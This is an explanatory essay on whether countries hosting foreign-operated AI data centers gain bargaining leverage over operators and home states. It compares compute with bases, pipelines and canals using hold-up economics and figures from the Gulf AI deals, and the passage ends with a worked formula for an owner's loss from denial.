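# Does hosting foreign AI data centers give a country leverage? How compute differs from bases, pipelines and canals

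## What hosting foreign AI compute involves, and why hosts gain power over fixed installations

An AI data center is one or more buildings full of specialised chips that train AI models or run finished ones to answer requests (inference). "Compute" is the calculating capacity inside. Many countries want AI data centers on their soil, but few have companies able to equip and run them, so they invite foreign companies in. The operator is the company that runs the data center, and it may own none of the land, buildings or chips. The host state is the country where the data center stands. The home state is the country where the operator or the chip supplier has its headquarters, usually the United States.

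Host leverage is a host state's ability to win concessions from the operator or the home state because an installation is on its soil. Countries that hosted military bases, pipelines and canals often had this leverage. They won rent, aid or political favours because the owner could not move the installation. It is much less clear whether hosting foreign AI data centers gives a country the same leverage.

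Whether hosting brings leverage matters most to middle powers, countries with money, electricity or a useful location but no leading AI companies of their own. Computer Weekly reported an estimate by the World Economic Forum and the consultancy Bain that the United States and China take about 65% of global investment in the AI value chain. The two organisations advise other countries to aim for "strategic interdependence", a mix of selective local investment and trusted partners. But interdependence requires the weaker side to hold something the stronger side would miss. A foreign data center might meet that requirement, or it might make the host more dependent. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) in Cambridge warned that public spending on AI in Britain could entrench the dependencies that a sovereign AI strategy should reduce.

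### Why an owner who cannot leave has to bargain

The economic argument starts with what Klein (2009), in *Asset specificity and holdups*, calls specific assets, which are worth much more inside one relationship than outside it. His example is Fisher Body, which greatly expanded its capacity to make car bodies for General Motors in 1919. There was no spot market for car bodies, so if General Motors had stopped buying, Fisher could not have switched the new capacity to another carmaker immediately or without cost.

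Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, put numbers on the exposure. A printer installs a press and rents its services to a publisher for $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day and paying off its purchase costs $4,000, so the printer just breaks even. Moved elsewhere, the press would be worth only $1,000 a day. The calculation is then:

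quasi-rent = revenue − running costs − value elsewhere = 5,500 − 1,500 − 1,000 = $3,000 a day

The quasi-rent is what the owner would lose by leaving, so it is also the most that someone else can extract before the owner leaves. Suppose a second publisher would pay $3,500 a day for the press where it stands. The first publisher can then break the agreement and push the price down to just above $3,500, which takes nearly $2,000 a day from the printer. With no second customer at the site, the whole $3,000 is at risk. The printer keeps printing anyway, because the purchase price is a sunk cost, money already spent that leaving would not recover. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

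A host state is like a publisher with no rival, because no other government can offer the owner better terms for the same plot of land. In principle, the owner loses less by accepting any tax, rent increase or political demand that costs less than the quasi-rent than by refusing it. In a footnote, Klein and colleagues call the relevance of their analysis to foreign investment in politically unstable countries "painfully obvious". The equation also implies that the host can extract little if the owner can get good value for the asset elsewhere, or if the asset will soon earn little anyway.

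The printer could also hold up the newspaper by threatening to pull out the press. A newspaper with an edition due that night would have to take the threat seriously, even if a court would later rule it illegal. Klein and colleagues think this is why newspapers generally own their presses, while book publishers, who can wait and can use a press anywhere in the country, generally do not. A host state whose hospitals and ministries run on a foreign operator's machines looks vulnerable in much the same way as the newspaper.

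The prospect of future business also restrains hosts. A customer who cheats a supplier once may lose that supplier for good, and the paper treats this fear as a major reason why informal agreements hold at all. It should matter a good deal for data centers, since operators periodically replace their chips with a newer generation, and a host that has just taken advantage of the operator cannot count on getting the next batch.

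In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), Raymond Vernon, a Harvard scholar of multinational companies, described how bargaining power shifts over time from a foreign company to its host country, a pattern he called the obsolescing bargain. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) sets out the steps. At first the company has the upper hand because it can choose among several countries and has skills the host lacks, so the host offers incentives. Once the company has built its mine or refinery, the host can hold it hostage. Profits may turn out larger than expected, and the government sees them leaving the country. Local firms learn the business and could perhaps take over. Vernon's last book, reviewed in *The realist adjusts the sails* (Eden, 2000), sums up the host's attitude at this stage as "What have you done for me lately?" The government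 now asks for more, from higher taxes to expropriation.

The model fitted the wave of nationalisations in the early 1970s. It has fitted later events less well, and Eden and colleagues report that most specialists in international business had come to think it was no longer useful. Even in mining, the outcome depended on what the company had done beforehand. When Chile nationalised its copper industry in 1971, two American companies fared very differently. Kennecott, which had built up allies inside and outside the country, got nearly full compensation, while Anaconda, which had no allies in Chile, got nothing. In manufacturing, and above all in high technology, Stephen Kobrin found in 1987 that hosts did not seem to gain bargaining power over time. A company that keeps bringing in new technology keeps the host dependent on it. In the Mexican car industry the pattern was reversed. The government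 was strongest when the companies still wanted to get in, and it lost power once they had become closely tied to the local economy.

A data center is hard to place in this literature. It resembles a mine in how much money goes into one spot, but it also resembles a high-technology factory in its dependence on a continuing supply of foreign equipment and know-how. Hosts have tended to gain the advantage over mines with time, while companies have tended to hold it with such factories, so these comparisons alone don't settle much about who would have the advantage with a data center.

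Bases, pipelines and canals give their hosts leverage because they are hard to replace, but their users can still find alternatives. A military base gives a foreign army reach into a region, so the host can charge more for it, as Kyrgyzstan did in 2009 when it more than tripled the rent on the American air base at Manas. A pipeline delivers only along its fixed route, so a country in the middle can interrupt the flow or charge for it. A canal saves ships a voyage around a continent, and the state that controls it can collect a good part of what that saving is worth. Yet the Americans left Manas in 2014 and moved the work to Romania, Russia laid gas pipes under the Baltic Sea to avoid Ukraine, and tankers sailed around Africa during the eight years when the Suez Canal was shut. Compute therefore differs from these installations in degree, and the comparison depends on how slow and expensive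 it is to leave each one.

### The layers of a data center

A mine has one owner, more or less, and one thing worth seizing. A data center is a stack of things with different owners, and the host state has a grip on some and hardly any on others. Arrangements vary from site to site, but the usual pattern is roughly this:

| Layer | Who usually owns it | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Land and permits | The operator, a property developer or a public landlord owns the land; public authorities issue the permits | The host state, nationally or through a local authority |
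| Grid connection | A utility or grid company, often state-owned or closely regulated | The utility, or the host state through it |
| Building and cooling | The operator, or a property company that leases space to it | The property company under its lease; the host state through water permits, inspections or seizure |
| Chips | The operator, its customer, or a finance company that leases them out | The owner, by shipping them away; the host state, by impounding them; the home state, by refusing licences for new ones |
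| Control plane | The cloud company or equipment supplier | That company, or the home state by giving it an order |
| Models and data | AI developers own the models; customers own most of the data | The developers and customers, by moving or deleting their copies |

The control plane is the software that starts, stops, authorises and updates the machines. Staff in another country often run it.

The host has the most control over the physical layers of AI infrastructure, such as power and water. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) explains that once a rack of chips draws more than about 20 to 30 kilowatts, which is now common, air alone cannot remove the heat, and the operator has to install liquid cooling. That can increase the demand for water, so a water permit may limit the project. Chips are useless without enough power and cooling. They can also arrive fairly quickly, while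 substations, power lines and permits take much longer, so a site that already has all three is valuable in itself. Cruzes works for Ciena, a maker of network equipment, and writes in a personal capacity. His larger claim, that sovereignty over AI depends on optical networks and automated control, suits Ciena's business, but the points about heat and power are standard engineering.

He also distinguishes legal sovereignty (jurisdiction and formal ownership) from operational sovereignty (the practical ability to see what a system is doing and act on it). A host state has legal sovereignty over everything on its territory, and operational sovereignty over the power supply and perhaps the cooling water. Whether it also has operational sovereignty over the control plane depends on the contract and on who employs the engineers.

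The AI developer, at the top layer, adds another foreign party. The Bank for International Settlements notes that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic lead in AI models but have a limited presence in the markets for compute and cloud services, where they are building capacity through partnerships and investment deals. So the developer may rent compute from a data center operator, which may in turn rent the building from another company. A government that wants a concession has to work out which of these companies it is threatening. Cutting the power hurts all of them, including any local firm involved.

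### Who operates the data centers outside the United States

The best count of AI data centers by operator nationality comes from Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*. They found 775 existing or planned projects in 123 of the 193 countries they searched, with about $360 billion of recorded investment. They asked an AI search tool the same question about each country, then checked the underlying news articles, government announcements and industry reports by hand. For each project they recorded the operator's nationality, along with funders, hardware suppliers and builders. Chip counts are rarely public, so they used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity.

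American companies operated 18% of the projects, but those projects accounted for 48% of the investment. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share of investment was 56%. Projects operated by companies from the host country accounted for 11% of all investment. The paper puts the foreign-operated share of investment at about 53%, but that figure seems to count Chinese companies inside China as foreign. Without them, the paper's breakdown gives about 49%, nearly all of it American.

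These numbers are less certain than they look. For 36% of the investment, the researchers could not identify an operator, partly because planned projects often haven't named one. If all those projects had domestic operators, the domestic share would rise from 11% to 47%. If they split the same way as the known ones, American companies would have about three quarters of the total. The researchers' search question used the term "sovereign compute projects", which may have turned up government-backed schemes more readily than ordinary commercial ones. Data collection stopped in the third quarter of 2024, so the count misses projects announced in the past two years.

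Richardson and colleagues counted a company as an "operator" if it ran the facility or provided the cloud service. Much of what they measured is therefore probably the control plane, in buildings that someone else owns. Their figures show reasonably well which foreign government could give orders about the machines, but they are a poor guide to who owns the real estate.

Under international law, a state can claim authority over what happens on its territory and over what its nationals, including companies, do abroad. Every foreign-run data center is therefore subject to claims from both the host country and the operator's home country. The researchers started with an outside estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. They added the 48% of the remainder that American companies run, and concluded that American legal authority reaches roughly 76% of the total.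 They warn that this may be too high, since Chinese investment is hard to see in public sources. They also make the more basic point that a legal claim isn't the same as control, which depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and what the governments have agreed between themselves.

Only five countries (Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia) had both American and Chinese operators. Elsewhere, as far as the data show, a host that fell out with its foreign operator had no operator from the rival power already in the country to turn to. Setbacks such as delays, cancellations or trouble finding customers had affected 12% of the projects, with higher shares in Russia (36%), Malaysia and Pakistan (30%) and Ireland (27%). The most common causes were shortages of money, power, skills or chips, and political or regulatory trouble in the host country. In the Netherlands the cause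 was consistently environmental rules. So host governments do hold up data centers, but a planning dispute is not a bargaining strategy, and the figures don't show any government winning a concession this way.

Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, make a similar distinction for the whole AI industry. They divide the supply chain into 137 elements, from helium to data center capacity. For each country, they identify the elements its companies supply (headquarter territory) and those produced or run on its soil under foreign ownership (production territory). Switzerland holds nine positions in the chain through its companies and one through its territory, while Vietnam holds one through its companies and four through its territory. A country that hosts a foreign data center gains a production-territory position. Liu and Turobov note that neither kind of position establishes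 government control by itself. They also found that about a third of all references in 117 policy documents were to four elements, one of which was hosting jurisdiction and data governance, while a third of the elements were never mentioned. This suggests that governments pay more attention to where the servers stand than to the parts and services that keep them useful.

### Denial, capture and who feels the threat

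A host state can threaten denial, which means stopping the owner from using the site, for example by cutting the power or withdrawing a permit. It can also threaten capture, which means taking the equipment and using it.

Hosts could make both threats against Vernon's mines. A government that seized a copper mine could sell the copper if it found engineers to run the mine. After Egypt took over the Suez Canal in 1956, ships continued to pay tolls. With a foreign air base, denial was usually the only threat worth making, because the aircraft could leave and the host had little use for an empty runway.

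For denial, the host needs control only over the inputs in the top rows of the table (land and permits, grid connection, building and cooling), where it is strong. Denial can hurt the operator even if a court later rules it unlawful, because an operator whose permit is suspended for six months loses six months of revenue. For capture, the host needs everything in the table. It would have to keep the chips running, bypass or replace the software that authorises them, find spare parts and staff, and have a model worth running. A successful capture would give the government the use of the data center, whereas denial would leave it with an idle building, less tax revenue and a worse reputation among investors, so the operator has more reason to suspect that a threat of denial is a bluff.

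The force of a shutdown threat also depends on whether it is aimed at the operator or its home state. The operator would face lost revenue and broken contracts, so companies have reason to plan for a shutdown. Chatham House (2026), the London foreign policy institute, advises them to run regular stress tests that model a sudden loss of market access or a forced separation of their infrastructure. A shutdown may have little effect on the home state. If 54% of the world's capacity is in the United States, a host with 5% of the rest has about 2% of the total. Losing that would hurt one company, but Washington could tolerate it unless the site did something it particularly needed.

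Pressure on the operator can still reach its home state, but the home state may respond by opposing the host. In 1981 Vernon asked, in a passage quoted by Eden, what governments would do about the fact that so many of their companies were "conduits through which other sovereigns exert their influence". When Canada tried to take more control of its oil industry under the National Energy Program, the foreign oil companies moved drilling rigs out of the country, cancelled new investments and got the American government to take their side, and the program failed.

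The home state might need the host's goodwill more than the operator does if it wants to enforce its AI rules abroad. Richardson and colleagues suggest that the United States could use American operators to enforce its rules in foreign data centers, but they expect that it would have to negotiate this with the host countries. A host's consent would then matter to the US government even if the host had only a small share of the world's chips.

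Five features set compute apart from the base, the pipeline and the canal:

1. The chips lose much of their value within years, so the quasi-rent shrinks even if nobody interferes with the site.
2. The operator can run most of the system from another country, which leaves the host with less practical control than its legal authority suggests.
3. Some of the work can move over a network to another data center while the hardware stays behind.
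4. Advanced chips generally need an export licence from the home state, so a host that seizes one generation may not get the next.
5. The supplier or operator might be able to disable some of the equipment remotely, which would weaken a threat of capture but do nothing to stop a host from cutting the power.

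## Two opposed answers: the host loses its leverage, or keeps it

Most of these features seem to weaken the host, and taken alone they could suggest that a foreign data center gives a government almost nothing to bargain with. Some researchers in Washington have come to nearly the opposite conclusion. They worry that American companies that build abroad are giving foreign governments leverage over the United States that will be hard to undo.

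### The case against host leverage

No one author makes this case from start to finish, but its parts are easy to find, mostly in writing about what the United States could demand in return for its chips. Put together, they run roughly like this:

1. Only American companies and their partners can supply advanced AI chips in large numbers, so a host that seizes a data center cannot count on getting replacements.
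2. The seized chips go out of date within years, and the models running on them fall behind unless the developer keeps updating them.
3. The operator can move its work to other data centers.
4. The host's own companies and ministries depend on American chips, cloud services and models, which the United States can withdraw.
5. A serious threat would therefore cost the host more than it cost the operator or Washington. Both sides know this, so the threat wins nothing.

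The point about chips has the most support. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* appeared after President Trump announced AI agreements with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia in May 2025. It argues that only the United States can currently supply high-end chips at scale. Chinese firms can't match the quantity or the quality because export controls deny them advanced chipmaking tools. Washington could therefore make continued access to chips conditional on concessions from the host countries. The article suggests limits on Gulf investment in Chinese chip and AI companies, and a switch to American cloud services for government systems such as the UAE's TAMM platform, which runs on a cloud run by the Chinese company Tencent.

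Egan (2025) gives the market shares behind this argument in *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the think tank CNAS (the Center for a New American Security). The American company Nvidia has about 90% of the market for AI processors in data centers, and TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. Egan thinks that the UAE may resist American security requirements, but that accepting them is probably its most practical option while nobody else can sell it comparable chips.

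The UAE had already accepted some. G42, its leading AI company, agreed to give up Chinese partnerships and technology before the US government approved chip exports to a Microsoft-run facility there in December 2024. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* reports that even after the announcements of May 2025, the chips did not arrive at first because older rules still required government approval. But G42's concession was less complete than it sounds. Egan notes that its Chinese investments reportedly went to another fund under Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who chairs G42 and is the country's national security adviser. Saudi Arabia conceded less. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* points out that it kept the Chinese company Huawei in its 5G network and still won approval for American chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. So being the only supplier gets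 the United States much of what it asks for, but not all of it.

In *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) urge democracies to build more data centers at home. But they concede that a host does not automatically control the models that companies train on its soil, and that any version running locally will fall behind without continued access to the provider. This limits what a government could gain by seizing a data center, though it could still use the models that some developers publish openly, which anyone with suitable chips can run. A university in Abu Dhabi has already built a reasoning model, K2 Think, on an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

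It is less certain that work can move away quickly. After Iran struck Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain in March 2026, some people in Washington proposed moving AI work out of the Gulf. Soliman (2026) describes the proposal and disagrees with it in *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf’s AI Ambitions*. The proposal is not evidence that moving would be quick or cheap.

*The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Pablo Chavez, 2026) makes the argument about dependence most clearly. Chavez calls the American power to cut off technology a kill switch and writes that "the switch follows American inputs". A European company may own a data center in Europe and still run it on American chips, software and updates. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI developer Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models, and Anthropic complied by disabling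 them for everyone. Washington has since reversed the order. Allied leaders reportedly responded to the suspension by discussing a channel to restore access for trusted partners, so in the short run they seem to have wanted access more than independence.

*Sovereign by necessity* (2026) describes the same dependence on a larger scale. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind the most advanced AI, and almost every other country gets access to it through foreign companies' services. Hosting the machines may not give a government much say in how they are used. *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that Amazon's infrastructure in the Gulf hosted local banking and civil services while also processing targeting data for American military operations. Gulf governments had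 no meaningful say before the strikes began. War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, compares Gulf data centers with military bases but treats them as a source of American influence over the hosts. It argues that as the United States closes bases in the Middle East, American-backed data centers take over some of their work.

In *Datacenter Delusions*, the policy writer Anton Leicht says that keeping the chips would be "strategic suicide" for a host in normal times. He makes an exception for a serious escalation between the United States and China. If the outcome depended on AI, a host could change sides and take its chips with it, and the equivalent of two million H100s (an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power) might matter a great deal. A host could make that threat in an extreme crisis, but it would not be much use in a dispute over taxes.

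This is a strong case against capture but a much weaker one against denial. The host's dependence on the United States also doesn't rule out American dependence on the host. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* describes American firms as relying on Gulf energy and capital, and Gulf states as relying on American technology.

American retaliation can also harm the United States, and some of it works slowly. Refusing to ship the next batch of chips may not hurt the host for a year or more, while a power cut hurts the operator at once. Chavez warns that every visible cut-off gives other countries another reason to replace American technology. American officials have called their promise of chips to the UAE "ironclad", and he thinks breaking it without a compelling reason would damage American interests. Egan herself expects the American advantage to be temporary, because China will export advanced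 compute aggressively once it can produce enough.

### The case for host leverage

Those who think hosts gain leverage start from the cost of leaving. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) argues that data centers are expensive investments, and that large parts of the American AI industry could come to depend on facilities abroad. Host states might then acquire "structural leverage" over American technological and economic decisions, which they could use in a diplomatic dispute or a crisis. The United States would have difficulty unwinding that leverage because relocation is so expensive.

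This kind of leverage might not require an open threat. If American officials know that a quarrel with the host could put an important data center at risk, they may avoid the quarrel. That would be valuable to the host, but outsiders would find it very hard to detect.

Brookings compares the danger with the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips, though it calls the comparison imperfect and thinks AI data centers are unlikely to become as concentrated. A similar dependence could still develop if training clusters that are slow and costly to rebuild ended up mostly outside the United States. The United States might then have to make new security commitments to defend them. For a host, such a commitment could be worth far more than rent. Just Security mentions speculation that Gulf states invested in American AI partly to secure Washington's protection in a future without oil. But Taiwan's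 position also rests on local companies that own the factories and know how to run them. A country that hosts a foreign operator's data center may neither own it nor know how to run it.

The Brookings paper says that training is far less tied to a location than inference, which often has to be near users to answer them quickly. That mobility may limit a host's leverage before a company builds. But once the company has built a huge cluster in one country, it may be stuck there, like the printer with the installed press, even if it could have chosen any of ten. The paper asserts that the cost of moving after construction is high but doesn't estimate it. It is the first in a series and says only that hosts "may" gain leverage. Later papers will assess how likely the various threats are.

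Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a government can more easily regulate, inspect and negotiate with a company that has sunk capital in its territory than with one that serves it from another continent. The government can tax the company, make it work with local partners, require it to keep certain data in the country and encourage it to share knowledge. They also expect hosts to have a substantial say over which safety tests AI models must pass and which uses are allowed, although the developers' home countries have the first claim. These gains are smaller than a security guarantee, but a host can pursue many of them through ordinary laws and permits, without threatening to shut anything down.

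Chatham House advises middle powers to use their location, energy and market access to attract infrastructure, and to get written guarantees of access, including the conditions under which either side may suspend the arrangement. A host that follows this advice does much of its bargaining before construction starts, when its leverage comes from having something scarce to offer.

Egan also thinks data centers create lasting dependence, but she expects the host to be the dependent side. She argues that countries can switch software and AI models fairly easily, but that the cost of replacing whole data centers and their chips will probably keep most countries with their first supplier. She points to Huawei's 5G equipment, which Britain and the United States decided to remove after installing it widely. BT, the British telecoms company, estimated its own cost at about $646 million over five years.

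The two arguments are compatible because they concern different owners. BT had bought the Huawei equipment, so BT paid to replace it. If an American operator owns the chips and leases the building, the operator bears much of the loss from leaving, while the host loses the services and the tax revenue. If a local company has bought the chips, the host's side bears most of the financial loss, and the American supplier has already been paid. A government that wants leverage over foreign companies may therefore do better if those companies buy the equipment themselves, even though local ownership would look more like sovereignty.

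### Could a host act like an oil producer?

Phillips-Robins and colleagues go further, arguing that a country or coordinated bloc that hosts a meaningful share of the world's AI infrastructure could gain something like the power OPEC members have in energy markets. Members of OPEC, the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries, coordinate how much oil they produce. For AI, hosting even a single-digit percentage of world supply would probably be enough to do real harm, as long as the host could credibly threaten to take it offline.

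Few hosts have even that much. By the paper's figures, the United States had about three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in 2025 and China had 14%, which leaves around 11% for all other countries. The European Union had less than 5%. Leicht sets a similar threshold, based on the roughly 5% of world oil production that a major oil power controlled in the 2010s. In 2025 he estimated that the UAE might reach 5% to 10% of the world's compute if everything went well. The EU's planned "gigafactories" and France's projects together would provide perhaps 2% in early 2027. On these numbers only the UAE might qualify, and Leicht made that estimate before the war with Iran.

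A government with enough compute on its soil would also have to be able to switch it off. The UAE could probably do so. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that Emirati officials can direct state-owned utilities to prioritize AI projects, and the same authority would presumably let them disconnect a data center. In most other countries, utilities have to follow complex regulatory procedures, so a sudden political order to cut the power would be less believable. Leicht suggests that a host could also restrict supply less openly, using pretexts such as energy shortages, double bookings or necessary repairs.

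A host country would find it harder to profit from a shutdown than an oil producer would. An oil producer that cuts output can sell the oil later, and may get a higher price for what it still sells. An idle data center saves some electricity, but the lost computing hours can't be recovered, and the chips keep ageing. Any rise in the price of compute would mostly benefit the American companies that own much of the world's remaining compute. Under the reported terms for the UAE, the Emirati company G42 would receive only 20% of the imported chips, and American companies would receive the rest. If the UAE reached 10% of the world's compute on those terms, G42 would control about 2%.

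In one respect compute gives its host more power than oil does. Leicht points out that a country can fill a petroleum reserve but cannot stockpile AI output, so users would feel a loss of supply immediately. The length of the disruption would depend on spare capacity elsewhere. In 2019 an attack on Saudi Arabia's Abqaiq plant cut oil output by 5.7 million barrels a day, between 5% and 6% of world supply. According to *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*, Saudi Arabia restored full output within weeks, thanks to spare capacity, duplicate processing lines and quick repairs. Losing a similar share of compute could do more damage if other data centers were already full, but might do less if operators could postpone some training and use those chips to serve customers.

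OPEC's members also act together, and compute hosts so far do not. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have at times coordinated through OPEC, but *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* finds that they are building rival AI infrastructure, which weakens the region's position against technology providers. Even if hosts did unite, the country they would most want to pressure already has about three quarters of the supply, a problem OPEC never had. Withholding compute from that country would be a bit like an oil embargo against a country that produces most of the world's oil.

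One host acting alone therefore has little prospect of pressuring the United States as a whole, but it might be able to pressure a single company. A country with 5% of the world's compute could in principle host a third of one developer's capacity, and losing that third would be an emergency for the developer. The OPEC comparison obscures this possibility because barrels of oil are largely interchangeable, while a data center may run one company's most important service.

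Leicht thinks the lasting strength of an "AI oil power" would be its ability to get new chips running cheaply and in large numbers when other countries lack electricity or face local opposition. This seems more plausible than a cartel. But such a host gains influence by offering more capacity, and switching data centers off would damage its reputation.

### What the disagreement turns on

Much of this disagreement is about facts, such as how long the hardware stays valuable. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say operators replace chips and servers every three to six years. If the figure is three, a host that starts a dispute in the third year is threatening equipment the operator was about to replace. If it is six, or if the building and grid connection hold their value much longer than the chips, the operator still has a lot to lose.

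The speed of relocation matters just as much. Brookings assumes that moving is slow and expensive, while the case against host leverage requires operators to move their work before a threat does serious damage. Operators may be able to move software in hours, but only if chips are free elsewhere. If every other data center is full, the operator has to turn away customers or wait for new construction, and the host keeps its leverage in the meantime.

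How much a host has to fear from retaliation depends on who controls its chip supply. Richardson and colleagues rank chip export controls as the most far-reaching American lever over AI development abroad, with legal authority over American data center operators perhaps second. They add that foreign buyers may adopt substitutes over time. A host with a second supplier of good chips could risk a dispute that would be reckless for the UAE today.

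The fourth uncertainty is how much control the United States could exercise over the chips remotely. When the Gulf agreements were new, Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025) reported doubts about how much control it would keep over chips "thousands of miles away in the desert". A switch that could disable the chips remotely would discourage a host government from seizing them. But a government that knew about the switch would also have more reason to look for another supplier, which would eventually weaken American control of the chip supply.

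## A third answer: the host has leverage for a limited time

Both answers could be right about the same data center at different times. A host may have little to threaten while the site is an empty field, a lot in the month after the chips arrive, and much less three years later. On this view, a host has leverage only while it can threaten the owner with a large enough loss to win a concession.

In 2025, soon after the agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* identified how leverage would shift over time as a key question, because the deals would take years to carry out. If one side thought the other had broken the terms, Washington could withdraw or limit export licences, and the Gulf governments could freeze payments, turn back to Chinese suppliers or even try to seize the chips. The Gulf governments might also do this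 if AI became so important that they wanted more control over it.

The article did not predict which side would have more leverage at each stage. Many of the terms were still unknown, including whether G42 would own the whole Abu Dhabi cluster and rent most of it to American companies, and what penalties the United States could impose. But each option is available only at certain times. A government can freeze payments only while it still owes money, and it can seize chips only after they arrive. Refusing a licence stops only chips that have not yet shipped.

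Leicht, writing the same year, thought chips could still be useful as leverage even though they break and go out of date. He wrote that "a few years are a long time" when nobody can store AI output. A country could also use the compute it has now to get better terms on its next purchase.

### What a year is worth to an operator

The strength of a threat depends largely on how much lost time costs, and a financial model in *The Compute Coalition* gives public figures for this. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated the value of a hypothetical 100-megawatt AI data center, which is large but now too small to train the leading models, in ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. They added up twelve years of costs, taxes and revenue, valued the business at the end at eight times its average yearly operating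 earnings, and discounted future money at about 6% a year after inflation. They assumed the operator buys new chips every four years. They valued the US site at roughly $10 billion.

A year's delay cuts that value by about $550 million, more than the $441 million cut from doubling electricity prices. When the site first runs at full capacity, it brings in nearly $200 million a month, assuming the operator earns $10 an hour for each of its Nvidia GB200 chips and keeps 70% of them busy. The researchers relied mostly on public data and are less sure of the revenue estimates than of the costs. They warn that the model's trends are more useful than any single figure.

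A lost year costs only $550 million in the model, although twelve months of revenue at that rate comes to $2.4 billion, because the delay comes before the chips arrive. The operator earns its revenue later but also buys its chips later, so most of the money is postponed rather than lost. If the host cuts the power after the chips are in, the operator has already paid for them, and they lose value while they stand idle. The electricity it saves is worth less than 5% of the lost revenue in the model's American case. The $550 million is a discounted lifetime value and the $2.4 billion is plain revenue, so the two aren't strictly comparable. But the same twelve months could cost an operator roughly four times as much after the chips arrive as before, if none of the work can move elsewhere.

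The model also uses estimates of time to power, the number of months from project approval until a data center runs its first chips. These are about 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. A company that lost a site in one country and had to build another would face a similar delay.

These estimates are rough. Each one averages sites that wait for a grid connection with sites that start on their own generators (30 and 18 months, respectively, in the United States). The estimates leave out early planning and permits, and they stop when the first chips run, about a year before the site is full. Phillips-Robins and colleagues have moderate-to-low confidence in the figures for countries other than the United States. The UAE figure is based largely on one project, Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi, and does not allow for delays from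 the war with Iran.

### From approval to refresh

Before approval, the operator has spent very little and can still go elsewhere, so the host can ask for at most the difference in value between its site and the operator's next choice. In the model, a site in the UAE is worth 3.5% more than one in the United States, or about $350 million. If the Emirati government asked for more than that, the operator would do better to build in Texas. If a war brings a six-month delay, higher construction costs and war insurance, the UAE site is worth 1.7% less than the American one.

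The host can ask for more if other countries have no electricity to offer. An operator whose only alternative is to wait a year should be willing to give up about $550 million to avoid the wait. Phillips-Robins and colleagues tell governments that they will have a lot of room to shape the bargain if they can shorten approval times. The terms a host wins at this stage go into the contract, and the host gets them without having to threaten anyone.

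The operator commits more money during construction, but less than one might expect, because chips and other computing equipment make up about 70% of the capital cost in the model and the chips usually arrive last. The host can still hurt the operator by delaying the work. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a three-month delay would cost $178 million and a six-month delay $353 million. If the operator has borrowed the money, interest builds up during the delay, and lenders may renegotiate or pull out.

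The home state can also delay the project by withholding chips, as the United States did in the Gulf. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* announced the ground-breaking for the Abu Dhabi campus in May 2025. According to Just Security's follow-up article of July 2026, the department did not approve chips for G42 until November 2025, and reportedly did so only after pressing the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges. By July 2026, G42 had received only a "first batch". Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts are now finished and that the site is entering commissioning, when engineers test the systems before full operation.

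So the UAE is only now close to having much on this campus that it could seize or shut down, yet it has already won a very large concession. In July 2026 the United States lifted its restrictions on selling AI chips to the UAE, and Just Security saw little that the United States had received in return. The article mentions Emirati support in the war with Iran and the Trump family's financial ties to G42's royal owner as possible reasons. The UAE could hardly have won the concession by threatening to seize or shut down the campus, because it wasn't finished. The UAE's success therefore doesn't support the idea that leverage begins when the chips arrive.

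That idea still makes economic sense. The host's position is probably strongest just after the chips arrive, when the operator has spent nearly everything it will spend on that generation, the chips are earning the most they ever will, and customers are starting to depend on them. This is Vernon's obsolescing bargain on a shorter timetable. Threatening to capture the chips is also most attractive then, if the host can run them at all, because they are the newest equipment.

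As the chips age, the host's position weakens even if nobody does anything. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that monthly revenue could fall from nearly $200 million into the tens of millions before the operator replaces the chips. The speed of the decline is uncertain because it depends on demand and on how quickly better chips appear. A copper mine also runs down, but its remaining copper doesn't become obsolete.

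At refresh, the operator decides whether to put the next generation of chips into the same building. It loses little by giving up the old chips, which makes this a bit like the stage before approval. But the building, cooling and power equipment still have years of use left, because in the model their useful life is 15 years, compared with four for the chips. An operator that leaves gives up a working site and may have to wait about two years for another. The host also has something to lose, because it wants the new chips and can't make them itself.

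### A worked example

The example below is illustrative. It estimates what an owner would lose if a host shut down a 100-megawatt site for good:

owner's loss from denial = r × [(1 − s) × min(T, remaining chip life) + s × d]

Here r is the site's monthly revenue, s is the share of its work that can move to other data centers, d is the number of months the move takes, and T is the number of months the owner needs to replace the site. "Min" means the smaller of the two numbers in brackets. If the chips have less than T months left, the owner loses revenue only until it would have retired them anyway.

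In the formula, the owner loses all its revenue until the move is complete. After that, it loses only the revenue from work that cannot move, until a replacement site opens or the chips reach the end of their life.

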